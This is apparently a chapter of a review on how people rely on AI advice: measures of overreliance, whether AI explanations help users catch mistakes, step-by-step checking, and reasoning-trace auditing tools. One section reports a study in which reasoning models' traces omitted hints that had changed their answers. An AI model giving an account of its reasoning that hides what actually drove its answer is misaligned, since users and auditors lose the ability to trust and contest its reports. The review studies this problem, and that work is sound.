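Some studies ask participants to predict the AI's answer, which is a proxy task, or to say which system they trust, rather than measuring the decisions they make with the AI's help. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested both measures with 24 photographs of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75% of the time. Its explanation was either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

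In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. They did equally well, at 64%, whether the AI showed similar plates or listed ingredients, and 62% preferred the AI that showed similar plates. In the actual task, people had to judge the fat content themselves. Of the 65 who saw explanations, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and a similar majority trusted it more. But when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with similar plates and 48% with ingredients. A designer would therefore have seen no difference between the explanations in the proxy-task scores, and following the decision-makers' preferences would have meant choosing the one with which people corrected fewer of the AI's errors.

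Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Their study is six years old and used a simulated system, but newer research on language models also suggests that questionnaires only roughly predict behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

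### How much effort did it take?

Effort is harder to measure than accuracy, and fewer studies measure it. Only five of the 22 papers in the *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* review measured mental demand or task load, so most can't show whether a gain was worth the extra effort.

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), the six-part questionnaire that He and colleagues used in their fact-checking experiment, measures how demanding a task felt. Researchers often average its ratings into one score, which can hide that a design lowers frustration but raises mental demand. Participants usually complete it after a block of cases, so it can't show which cases were difficult. It also can't show whether the effort went into checking the advice or figuring out a confusing screen.

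Time is easier to record and matters directly to an employer, but it is hard to interpret. Two minutes on a case may have gone to careful checking, slow reading or a phone call, and a participant who accepts an answer quickly may be careless or may already have known it.

Behaviour logs record which documents a person opened and what they clicked. They can show that nobody looked at an explanation, but not that someone who opened it read it. A click on "solve" doesn't prove that the person worked independently either, as Holstein and colleagues' bonus experiment showed. Even when people do use what they open, a total count of opened panels would combine different kinds of use. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used explanations more reported relying on the AI slightly more, whereas people who used the underlying evidence more reported relying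 on it less.

Researchers can also ask people to think aloud, but this may change the behaviour they want to observe. Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people think aloud during the actual food task, and eight preferred the explanations with similar plates, as most people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking acted as a form of cognitive forcing by making participants think harder about the explanations.

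### One word, several measures

"Overreliance" often refers to different quantities in different studies. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* identifies three views of reliance in the 22 papers it reviews. Ten papers take the traditional view, which compares the person's final answer with the advice. Another ten also consider the person's first answer, typically using RAIR and RSR. The remaining two classify reliance by whether the technology's influence was beneficial or harmful. Under this view, a person who corrects a mistake after receiving correct advice shows "beneficial over-reliance", which the other two views would count as a success.

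The record of 20 claims shows how much the choice matters:

| Definition of overreliance | Ines | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all wrong advice accepted, as in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze studies | 5/6 | 3/6 |
| Right first answers given up for wrong advice, as a share of all disagreements (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*) | 2/8 | 0/8 |
| Accepting a larger share of advice than the AI gets right (Schoeffer and colleagues) | Yes: 90% against 70% | Yes: 75% against 70% |
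| Switching more often than the ideal chooser, who switches in 5/8 of disagreements (Guo and colleagues) | Yes: 6/8 | No: 3/8, so he underrelies |

A user who accepts half of the wrong advice but never gives up a right answer can count as overreliant or underreliant, depending on the definition. Seven of the reviewed papers reported that their intervention improved appropriate reliance, five reported a worsening, and six reported no clear effect. Some of that disagreement may come from differences in how the studies measured reliance, so a tally of results means little unless the studies measured the same thing.

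### Small payments and few errors

Even if studies agreed on a measure, their experiments would usually differ from real work in ways that could change the results. In 20 of the 22 reviewed papers, the participants were novices, mostly paid online workers, and seven papers used a simulated AI. A novice may miss an error that a specialist would notice, so a low rate of caught errors may reflect the choice of participants as much as the workflow.

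Pay can also affect how much participants rely on AI advice. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' actual task received $5 and took ten minutes on average, or about 25 seconds per photograph before allowing for the questionnaires. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that a larger bonus reduced overreliance in their maze tasks, so experiments with flat pay or tiny bonuses may exaggerate how readily people accept wrong advice when an error has consequences for them. These experiments could also understate how readily an employee accepts wrong advice when they have a long queue of cases and no reward for catching errors.

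A more basic limit is how few wrong recommendations each participant sees. In the food experiment, each participant saw only three with each kind of explanation. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right on seven of ten decisions and a person accepts seven of its recommendations at random, she has an 18.3% chance of scoring higher than the AI. Paul's result could also be luck, since someone who switched on three of his eight disagreements at random would match his 15 about 18% of the time. A longer test doesn't always solve the problem. If the AI is right on 60 of 100 decisions and a person accepts 95 at random, she still has about a 31% chance of beating it. Averaging over hundreds of participants removes most of this luck, but if they all see the same few errors, the result may depend on how easy those errors are to spot.

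Researchers plant many errors so that they have enough to measure, but a system that is wrong a quarter of the time may keep people more alert than one that rarely fails. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people overrelied on highly skilled AI agents and underrelied on less skilled ones. The length of the experiment may also affect alertness, but most studies in the review measured one-off interactions, and few followed how reliance changed with experience. In the food experiment, the first error came on the fourth question and five more followed. A person who sees her first error after a month of correct advice may have stopped checking by then.

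## Do the AI's stated reasons help people catch its mistakes?

An explanation might prompt a person who has stopped checking the AI's answers to look again, or it might reassure her that she doesn't need to. In many early experiments, people got more answers right when the AI's answers came with explanations, but the AI was usually much better at the task than they were, so they could have improved just by accepting more of its advice. In one test on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%.

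### Highlighted words in reviews

Bansal, Wu and colleagues removed this advantage in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Online workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative. In pilot tests, people alone were right on 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews, and the AI was right on 84% of each set. A third task used law-school admission questions, on which people scored 67% and the AI 65%. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text in the reviews and a one- or two-sentence argument for the law-school questions.

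People and the AI together did better than either did alone, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

In the film review described earlier, a reader who sees the praise highlighted may stop before reaching the complaint. In a pilot study with 150 workers, highlighting the evidence for both labels weakened this effect. But people did better overall when the highlights supported only the AI's answer, because those highlights helped them more when the AI was right.

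These results are dated because the AI was a text classifier and people wrote the arguments for the law-school questions. Language models can now write their own arguments for any answer, and many products show users some version of the model's reasoning.

### Reasoning from an AI that lacks a key fact

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* tests whether such reasoning helps people use knowledge that the AI lacks. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) paid 752 online participants to act as hiring managers. Each job applicant had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula that gave personality fit the most weight turned these ratings into the right answer. Participants inferred the pattern from ten past hiring decisions and earned 7.5 cents for each correct answer.

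In the first 20 rounds, the participants and the AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had only the ratings for education and experience. In the last 20, participants also saw personality fit, and Chen and colleagues told them that the AI could not see it. The researchers had set the weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people in the first half and less accurate in the second. A sensible participant would therefore follow the AI closely at first and then rely on it less.

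In every round, participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. The researchers assigned about 250 people to each of three displays. One showed only a spinner and the words "AI is thinking", another showed a brief line of reasoning, and the third showed an extensive version with three lines. In the table, agreement is the share of final decisions that matched the AI's recommendation. The last column is the rise in accuracy, in percentage points, from the first half to the second.

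| Reasoning shown | Agreement without personality fit | Agreement with personality fit | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 |

All three groups relied on the AI less once they knew more than it did, but people who saw its reasoning cut back less. Seeing the reasoning raised agreement with the AI in both halves, and by more in the second, when the AI lacked the most important fact. If the reasoning had helped people judge the advice, it would have raised agreement in the first half and lowered it in the second.

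The effects are small. A four-point rise in agreement is less than one decision in 20. The smaller accuracy gains also need careful reading, because each is the difference between a group's accuracy in the first half and in the second. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning slightly improved accuracy in the first half, which would shrink the gain even if reasoning did no harm in the second. The agreement figures are clearer evidence that people gave the AI too much credit.

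An example from the experiment shows why the AI's reasoning was persuasive. The AI recommended rejecting an applicant rated 1 for education and 3 for experience, pointing out that the company had turned down someone with the same experience and much better education. Participants could confirm this from the ten past decisions. But those decisions also included two applicants with identical ratings for education and experience, only one of whom got the job. This suggested that something else had mattered, which the AI's reasoning did not mention. A participant could check every statement the AI made and still learn nothing about the effect of personality fit.

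### Why deciding first and shorter reasoning did not help

Recording a first decision did not prevent the effect. It ensured that people formed their own opinion before they saw the AI's advice. They could then see whether they disagreed with the AI, but they still had to decide which answer was right. The AI's answer came with an argument, while the participants had recorded only "hire" or "do not hire".

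This account is plausible, but Chen and colleagues did not test it. Everyone in the experiment decided before seeing the advice, so we can't know whether reasoning would have had a larger effect on people who saw the advice immediately.

The length of the reasoning made little difference either. Agreement in the second half was 81.3% with the brief version and 81.7% with the extensive one. Chen and colleagues found this surprising because research on persuasion generally finds that longer arguments persuade more. Simply seeing a sensible reason may have been enough to reassure people. The brief version already contained a complete argument for the recommendation, and the extensive one added two more for the same conclusion.

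The two versions were also closer in length than their names suggest. In the published example, the brief text has about 60 words and the extensive one about 175. The researchers considered the model's full reasoning trace too long to show, so they had a language model condense it into three reasons that supported the final decision, and they required the brief version to be clear and unambiguous. This editing probably removed signs of uncertainty and reversals that could have warned readers. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the tidy summaries that many products display, but weaker evidence about raw traces.

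### Understanding the advice and trusting it too much

A more recent experiment suggests that an explanation can have opposing effects on the same person. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000. They made a first judgment, saw the AI's answer, and then judged again. About half also saw which features of the car, such as its brand, had influenced the AI most.

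On average, each participant corrected a wrong first answer after right advice 0.6 times and gave up a right first answer after wrong advice 1.0 times, so listening to the AI did more harm than good. This counts less heavily against the AI because the researchers had altered the inputs to make it wrong half the time. Before that, it had been 98% accurate.

After the task, participants rated how well they understood the AI's reasoning, how competent it seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues then estimated how these ratings related to the number of right answers people gave up. Greater understanding had three estimated effects:

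- Through trust in the AI's competence: 0.796 × 0.265 = +0.211
- Through holding the AI responsible: 0.664 × 0.327 = +0.217
- Directly, with trust and responsibility held constant: −0.255

Overall, people who felt they understood the AI tended to give up more right answers (total association +0.173). They also tended to trust the AI more and to hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both were associated with giving up more right answers. Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who felt they understood it gave up fewer right answers, but this benefit was too small to offset the other two links.

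The evidence that explanations caused this harm is weaker than it might appear from the model. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, so the links between people's ratings and their decisions could have other causes. For example, someone who had just followed the AI's advice twelve times might have justified doing so by rating it as more competent. The simple correlation between seeing an explanation and giving up right answers was 0.105, and with 200 people it would have to reach about 0.14 to be unlikely to be chance. The experiment is better evidence of how explanations might mislead people than of how often they do.

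### When the explanation itself is wrong

An explanation can help people catch mistakes if it tends to look worse when the advice is wrong. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, studied what happens when it doesn't. They asked 136 people, most with some knowledge of birds, to identify the species in twelve photographs before and after seeing an AI's answer. Some participants saw a written description of the features that supported the answer, and others saw three photographs that were supposed to show the same species.

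Half of the AI's answers were wrong, and half of its explanations were incorrect. An explanation counted as correct if it matched the species the AI named, even when the AI named the wrong one. An incorrect explanation might describe a grey head for a species with no grey on its head. Each participant saw three cases of each combination.

Correct explanations made people more likely to accept right advice, but also more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice. This was clearest among the 42 people whom the researchers classed as experts and who saw photographs. When the AI was wrong, these experts kept their right first answer 29% of the time if its three photographs showed the species it had named, and 57% of the time if they did not. The mismatch made them suspicious, while matching photographs made the mistake more convincing.

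Non-experts' overall accuracy fell when the explanations were incorrect, from 48.8% to 42.9% with written descriptions and from 49.3% to 36.7% with photographs. These comparisons are within small groups, and the main analysis found no reliable difference between experts and non-experts in the effect on accuracy.

Under this design, people also could not benefit from judging the explanations. Correct explanations accompanied right and wrong advice equally often, so a faulty explanation did not indicate that the advice was wrong. In the maze experiments described earlier, by contrast, the highlighted route crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

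In most real systems, a bad explanation is probably a useful but imperfect sign that the answer is wrong. Suppose an AI answers 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and gives a visibly bad explanation for 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. That makes 80 wrong answers and 80 right answers with bad explanations. If a user reverses all 160, she fixes 80 errors and creates 80 new ones, so her accuracy stays at 80%. If she investigates them instead, she will find an error in half of the cases she checks, compared with one in five if she checked at random. But she will miss the 120 of the 200 wrong answers that have good explanations. As language models get better at writing convincing reasons for wrong answers, bad explanations become less useful as a warning.

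### What the pooled evidence shows

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual scores vary. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

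The AI's explanations made no statistically significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers might do better to study other questions, such as how to divide work between people and AI. But the analysis recorded only whether an explanation was present, not how easily people could check it, so benefits in some experiments may have cancelled out harm in others. The results varied widely, and the analysis had too few experiments to test whether explanations worked better with particular kinds of AI.

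The newer *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked small samples. The overall pattern was similar: people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). This time, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone than experiments without them (p = 0.002).

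This finding is more favourable to explanations, but it doesn't mean they help people catch mistakes. In the same analysis, people gained more from AI when it was better at the task than they were. The explanations may simply have led them to accept more of its advice. The researchers did not correct for the number of factors they tested, and they warn that experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways.

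Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) looked for such a difference in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. They returned to the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded whether participants were told the right answer after each case. Only ten papers included this kind of feedback. People given both explanations and feedback tended to outperform the person or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = 0.30). People given explanations but no feedback did worse than that benchmark (g = −0.31).

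A person who sees the right answer after each case can learn which of the AI's explanations tend to come with mistakes. Without that feedback, she can judge only how convincing they sound. The hiring, car-price and bird experiments all withheld feedback, so they may underestimate how well people could learn to use explanations over time.

The evidence is still thin. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 results, and its 95% credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or negative. As Berger and colleagues point out, none of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, people learned after each review whether they had been right, but explanations still did not improve on the AI's answer and confidence alone. This suggests that feedback isn't enough for people to learn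 from explanations, though it may be necessary.

Many workplaces could not provide this kind of feedback anyway. A fact-checker may learn within a day that a published claim was wrong, but a company rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed.

### Other reasons to give reasons

Explanations can be worth showing even if they don't help people tell right advice from wrong. When the AI knows at least as much as the user and is more accurate, she will usually make better decisions if she accepts more of its advice. This happened in the first half of the hiring experiment. An employer could get the same benefit by telling staff how accurate the system is, but staff may be more willing to follow advice that comes with a reason.

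Explanations also matter to the people a decision affects. An applicant who is told only that the system scored her 0 has nothing to dispute, but if the company tells her that she had too little experience, she can point out that the system missed a previous job. The ability to challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it is called contestability. The applicant may be better able than the hiring manager to spot the mistake because she knows her own work history.

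Reasons can also support accountability, since a manager who has to defend a decision needs to say what it was based on. But in the car-price experiment, the people who felt they understood the AI best also held it most responsible for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues note that legal systems do not treat an AI as able to bear responsibility. They suggest reminding users that the final decision is theirs and asking them to justify any change to their first answer. Their experiment did not test either measure.

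### Does a reasoning trace show what produced the answer?

Contesting a decision works best if the stated reason is the real one. Suppose an AI rejects an applicant because of her university's name but writes that she lacks experience. She could prove that she has the experience and still be rejected because of her university.

A reasoning trace can leave out something that affected the model's answer, even though the model produces the trace first. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When a hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning trace usually did not mention it.

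A user who read one of these traces would find an argument about the subject but no sign that the professor's opinion had influenced the model. She might still catch a mistake if the argument contained a step she could test, but she could not use the trace to learn why the model made the mistake or whether it would make it again. The experiment used models from early 2025 and a few kinds of planted hints, so it doesn't show how often newer models omit something important in ordinary use.

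The text on the screen may be further removed from the model's reasoning than the trace is. In the hiring experiment, Chen and colleagues instructed a language model to write the explanations after the decision, "as if you are figuring things out in the moment". The explanations read like someone thinking aloud, with phrases such as "I notice a clear case", and a reader could not have told from the text how they had been produced.

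To learn what affected a recommendation, an auditor can test the system directly. She could change only the applicant's university, run the case several times and see whether the recommendation changes. The experiment with hints works in much the same way, and it can reveal an influence that the trace never mentions.

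## Does dividing a decision into steps make it easier to check?

A reasoning trace may contain steps that a reader can test even if it leaves out what influenced the model. Testing them one at a time gives her smaller questions than judging the whole answer and shows her where any fault she finds is, but it also requires more judgments, and she can get any of them wrong. In one experiment, judging a claim in parts did not make fact-checkers more accurate. In another, people valuing used cars became more willing to accept the AI's advice when they saw it in parts. Students checking arithmetic found more mistakes when the steps were displayed more clearly, but those steps were already separate.

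### Fact-checking one sub-fact at a time

He and colleagues tested 233 online participants on ten claims, including the one about the GATS. Their AI system had split each claim into three sub-facts and was right about seven of the ten claims. Participants first worked on a claim using documents from Wikipedia. They then saw the AI's verdict and gave a final answer of "true" or "false", earning 5p for each correct one on top of a £4 fee. The researchers assigned each person to one of four workflows:

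- Advice only: people judged the whole claim with nine documents on one page, then saw the AI's verdict.
- Steps shown: people did the same, but the verdict came with the three sub-facts and the AI's answer to each.
- Steps judged: people judged each sub-fact in turn, with three documents for each, and could answer "uncertain". They then saw the verdict and the AI's answers alongside their own.
- Documents rated: people judged each sub-fact and also rated each document as useless, partly supporting, fully supporting or contradicting it.

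The simplest workflow produced the most accurate decisions, although He and colleagues had expected people who judged the steps to rely on the advice more appropriately than people who saw only the verdict. The last two columns of the table show averages of the published results for individual claims.

| Workflow | Accuracy on all ten claims | Accuracy when the advice was right | Accuracy when the advice was wrong |
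|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 71% | 86% | 34% |
| Steps shown | 67% | 86% | 24% |
| Steps judged | 66% | 80% | 34% |
| Documents rated | 62% | 74% | 32% |

Showing people the AI's steps didn't change their accuracy when the advice was right, but it made them worse at rejecting wrong advice. When their first answer was right and the AI's verdict was wrong, people who saw the steps kept their answer 47% of the time, compared with 73% in the advice-only group. These rates are rough, because each person saw only three wrong verdicts and often had the wrong answer to begin with. But they match the earlier finding that explanations can make an AI system more persuasive without making its mistakes easier to see.

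Judging the steps undid this harm. People who judged them rejected wrong advice 34% of the time, the same as people who saw only the advice. But they also rejected right advice more often (20% of the time, compared with 14%), so they were less accurate overall despite the extra work.

When an AI is right seven times out of ten, people improve on its answers only if they reject wrong advice at least 2.3 times as often as right advice. The advice-only group just managed this, with a ratio of 2.5. The ratio was 1.7 both for people who saw the steps and for people who judged them, and 1.3 for people who also rated the documents. Only the advice-only group did as well as the AI would have done alone.

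Rating the documents was meant to make people read them more carefully. It added 90 ratings to the 30 sub-facts they already had to judge. Participants who rated documents reported significantly higher mental demand than every other group, and more frustration than the advice-only group. They also judged the sub-facts less accurately than people who did not rate documents, and their ratings matched an expert's only 64% of the time. He and colleagues suspect that the mental effort outweighed any benefit from closer reading. They did not find a comparable rise in mental demand among people who only judged the sub-facts.

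### A push towards "false"

Part of the problem may be how the sub-facts combine. A claim is true only if all three of its sub-facts are true, so wrongly judging one of them false is enough to make someone reject a true claim. Participants judged 73% of the sub-facts correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would get all three sub-facts of a true claim right only 39% of the time (0.73³). If they combined their own answers, they would correctly reject a claim with one false sub-fact 86% of the time, because either spotting the false sub-fact or wrongly rejecting a true one would lead them to call the claim false.

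People did not have to combine their answers so mechanically, and the AI's verdict could correct them, but the results still tend in the same direction. On the five true claims, accuracy was 75% when people had only the AI's advice and 63% when they judged the steps. On the five false claims, it rose slightly, from 66% to 69%.

The largest drop in accuracy was on a true claim about the naval service of Adrian Haynes, a Wampanoag chief. In the advice-only group, 80% of people ended with the right answer, compared with 50% of those who judged each sub-fact. The AI correctly called the claim true, but the documents did not contain enough information to settle one of the sub-facts. Someone who has to answer a question about that sub-fact will notice the gap and may treat the missing evidence as a reason to reject the claim, while someone who reads nine documents for a general impression may never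 notice it. The GATS claim had no such gap, and almost everyone in both groups got it right.

The three claims on which the AI was wrong show a similar pattern:

| Claim | Correct answer | AI's verdict | Accuracy with advice only | Accuracy with steps judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hotel and train company's change of name | True | False | 33% | 15% |
| The size and origin of a New Guinea moth | False | True | 9% | 26% |
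| A group of emigrants crossing the Cumberland Gap | False | True | 59% | 63% |

Judging the steps helped people reject the two false claims that the AI had approved, but made them less likely to accept the true claim that it had rejected. If the study had used two true claims and one false one instead, the workflow might have seemed to make people worse at catching the AI's errors. Three claims are too few to tell whether the workflow helps in general.

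This explanation comes from comparing ten claims after the fact, and it does not explain why people who rated documents also did worse on false claims, with an accuracy of 57%. He and colleagues suggest instead that people who work through the steps become more critical of the AI's final advice. Those participants were more confident in their first answers and lost confidence after seeing the AI's verdict and steps. Either process could lead people to reject correct advice more often.

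The AI system is also dated. He and colleagues collected their data in January 2024 and used GPT-3.5 to split the claims and a smaller language model to check the sub-facts. The system was right on 67.7% of the 1,127 three-part claims from which they drew their sample. With a more accurate system, the tendency to reject good advice would do more harm. The researchers also kept only claims that the system had split correctly, so their results don't show whether users would notice a bad split, such as a sub-fact about the GATS that had lost the word "all".

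### Did accurate step-checkers do better?

He et al. argue that dividing a claim into parts can work for people who judge the parts well. They split everyone who had judged sub-facts into two halves by how many they got right. The more accurate half then got 70% of the claims right, compared with 58% for the other half.

The researchers describe the two halves as showing "high consideration" and "low consideration" of the steps, but they measured how accurately people judged the steps, not how carefully. A good reader will tend to do well on both the sub-facts and the whole claims, whichever workflow she uses. To show that accurate step-checking caused the better decisions, an experiment would have to make step-checking more accurate for some people and not for others. The attempt to do this by having people rate documents made step-checking less accurate.

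The better half also scored no higher (70%) than the whole advice-only group (71%), including its weakest members. A fairer comparison would be with the best readers in the advice-only group, but that group never judged sub-facts, so the researchers could not identify its best readers by the same test.

The half of participants who judged the steps more accurately were not noticeably better at resisting the AI's mistakes either. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 56% of the time, against 55% for the less accurate half. But right advice led them to correct 59% of their own wrong answers, against 41% for the less accurate half. So judging the steps well may keep people from rejecting good advice, but this experiment provides little evidence that it helps them catch bad advice.

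People who said they knew more about language models were slightly less accurate, though the correlation was weak (−0.16).

### Finding a planted error in arithmetic

Steps are more useful when people can test them without outside information. Suppose a student has to check an AI's calculation of the area, in square feet, of a bathroom floor that is ten 6-inch tiles wide and twenty tiles long. The floor is 60 inches (5 feet) wide and 120 inches (10 feet) long, so its area is 50 square feet. If one step of the AI's solution converts 60 inches to 6 feet, the student can see the mistake without consulting any documents.

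Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 undergraduates ten solutions each to problems of this kind. The students had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. Every solution had between four and seven steps, and the researchers presented them in one of four formats:

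- Plain text set out the steps in ordinary paragraphs.
- Interactive text displayed one step at a time.
- Interactive code wrote each step as a line of a simple program and kept a list of the current values.
- An interactive graph drew the quantities as points, joined by the operations that linked them.

The three interactive formats also placed the problem and a summary of its numbers beside the solution and showed each quantity in the same colour wherever it appeared.

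| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students scored significantly higher on both measures of accuracy with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text. Time did not differ significantly between any two formats, so students who used the graph found more errors without clearly taking more or less time.

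The share of solutions judged correctly is a weak measure, because nine of the ten solutions each student checked contained a planted error. A student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format, so an interface that only made students more suspicious would have looked like a success. Naming the faulty step is a much better test, since a suspicious student who guesses among four to seven steps will usually pick the wrong one. The graph's advantage was also larger on this measure, at 19 percentage points.

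Each student saw only one correct solution, too few to show how often a format leads people to reject good reasoning. In the fact-checking experiment, this kind of error caused most of the harm from judging the steps.

The paper's statistics also appear to contain a mistake. Zhou and colleagues report the same test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for accuracy, for finding the faulty step and for time, but three different sets of measurements are very unlikely to produce identical results. The paper reports separate figures for the comparisons between pairs of formats, but the repetition is a reason for some caution about its significance tests.

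The experiment also compared only ways of displaying steps, not divided solutions with undivided ones, because the plain text was already divided into steps. In the maze experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw a route drawn on the maze than when they read the same route as a list of moves. The arithmetic results fit that pattern, since the graph saved students from keeping track of where each number came from. But the interactive formats changed several features at once, so it is unclear whether the colours, the summary, the layout or the controls helped most.

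### Following an error through a long reasoning trace

A seven-step solution fits on one screen, but a reasoning trace can have more than a hundred steps, many of which abandon an idea or correct something the model wrote earlier. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine experienced users, who complained that traces were too long and that they could not connect conclusions to the statements behind them. The researchers built a tool, ReasonDiag, that marks suspect steps and draws lines from each one to the later steps that depend on it.

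They illustrate it with a question about how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The trace puts the launch in 1992 and subtracts to get 33. The subtraction is correct, but the launch was in 1990, so the answer should be 35. A reader who checks only whether each step follows from the one before will find nothing wrong with the last step.

ReasonDiag uses a language model to split the trace into sentences and set aside those that contain nothing to check, such as "Let us consider this approach". The model then records which earlier sentences each remaining sentence relies on. For factual claims, the tool searches the web and marks a sentence as an error if the sources contradict it. It also marks a sentence if the sources conflict with each other or if it finds none. For inferences, a language model translates the sentences into formal logic, and a program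 called a solver tests whether the conclusion follows. Even a small unstated assumption triggers a warning.

The researchers tested the tool on 13 traces in which human annotators had marked the errors. On average it found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its warnings were correct. When simply asked whether each sentence was wrong, GPT-5 found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its warnings were correct.

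At its average rates, ReasonDiag would give about 26 warnings on a trace with 100 checkable sentences and ten errors, and eight of the warnings would be correct. A user who read only the marked sentences would have far fewer to examine, but she would face 18 false alarms and miss two errors. The rates varied widely between traces. On one trace, the tool found every error, but only about one warning in 20 was correct.

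The connecting lines make false alarms somewhat easier to deal with. About 44% of the false alarms arose because the tool misjudged an early step and then marked later steps that depended on it. A user who finds that the early step is sound can dismiss the later warnings as well.

Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag on two traces and rated it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for helping them locate errors. The study had no comparison group reading plain traces, so it can't show that the tool helped them find more errors. In the sessions, people could diagnose a factual error immediately when the tool supplied evidence against the claim. Subtle errors of logic took longer and sometimes required knowledge of the subject, even when the tool had marked the right step.

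One participant examined a trace about a baseball player's 1977 season. He followed the lines back from the answer and found that the model had first given a statistic with the words "I'm not sure" and later used it as an established fact, without new evidence or any mention of the earlier doubt.

Users of many commercial products would struggle to make the same discovery. According to the researchers, in March 2026 the ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok interfaces showed summaries of the model's reasoning rather than the full trace. ReasonDiag can work with a detailed summary, but it can't recover a doubt that the summary leaves out.

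### When two parts of the advice agree

AI advice can also come in parts that the user cannot test. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether the asking price in each of 16 sale listings was reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 made one assessment from the photographs, another from specifications such as mileage and age, and an overall assessment from both. Everyone saw the overall assessment, which was right 75% of the time, and half the participants also saw the two separate ones.

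Seeing the separate assessments made people more willing to agree with the AI, but no better at judging when to do so. They accepted right advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%), but also rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). Their accuracy was 2.2 points higher, which was not statistically significant. With or without the assessments, people rejected wrong advice about 1.4 times as often as right advice.

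This happened only when the two assessments matched:

| Photographs and specifications | Separate assessments | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agree | Shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Disagree | Hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Disagree | Shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

People seem to have treated agreement as proof. But the researchers had chosen the listings so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no help in deciding whether to accept it. Both assessments also came from the same model and could repeat the same mistake about a car, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between two independent appraisers.

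Showing participants that the assessments disagreed changed almost nothing, although the disagreement might have served as a warning. The screen included no explanation of what a disagreement meant for the reliability of the advice. Some participants saw reasons for each assessment, but none of the reasons for one concerned the other, so they could not help anyone decide which to believe. In a working system, disagreement might well predict errors, and users could perhaps learn to use it if they found out afterwards which verdicts had been wrong.

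The experiment used only eight wrongly assessed cars with matching assessments and eight with conflicting ones, so the exact size of the effect may depend on those particular cars. But participants accepted both right and wrong advice more often when the assessments matched, and the right advice covered many more listings.

Across all the groups, people would have done better to accept everything. They rejected right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Each of the first kind cost a correct decision and each of the second gained one, so their accuracy was

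75% − 20.8% + 9.7% = 63.9%

Participants had some ability to recognise bad advice, since they rejected 39% of it and only 28% of the good advice. But good advice was three times as common as bad, so about two out of three rejections were mistakes.

### Why the results differ

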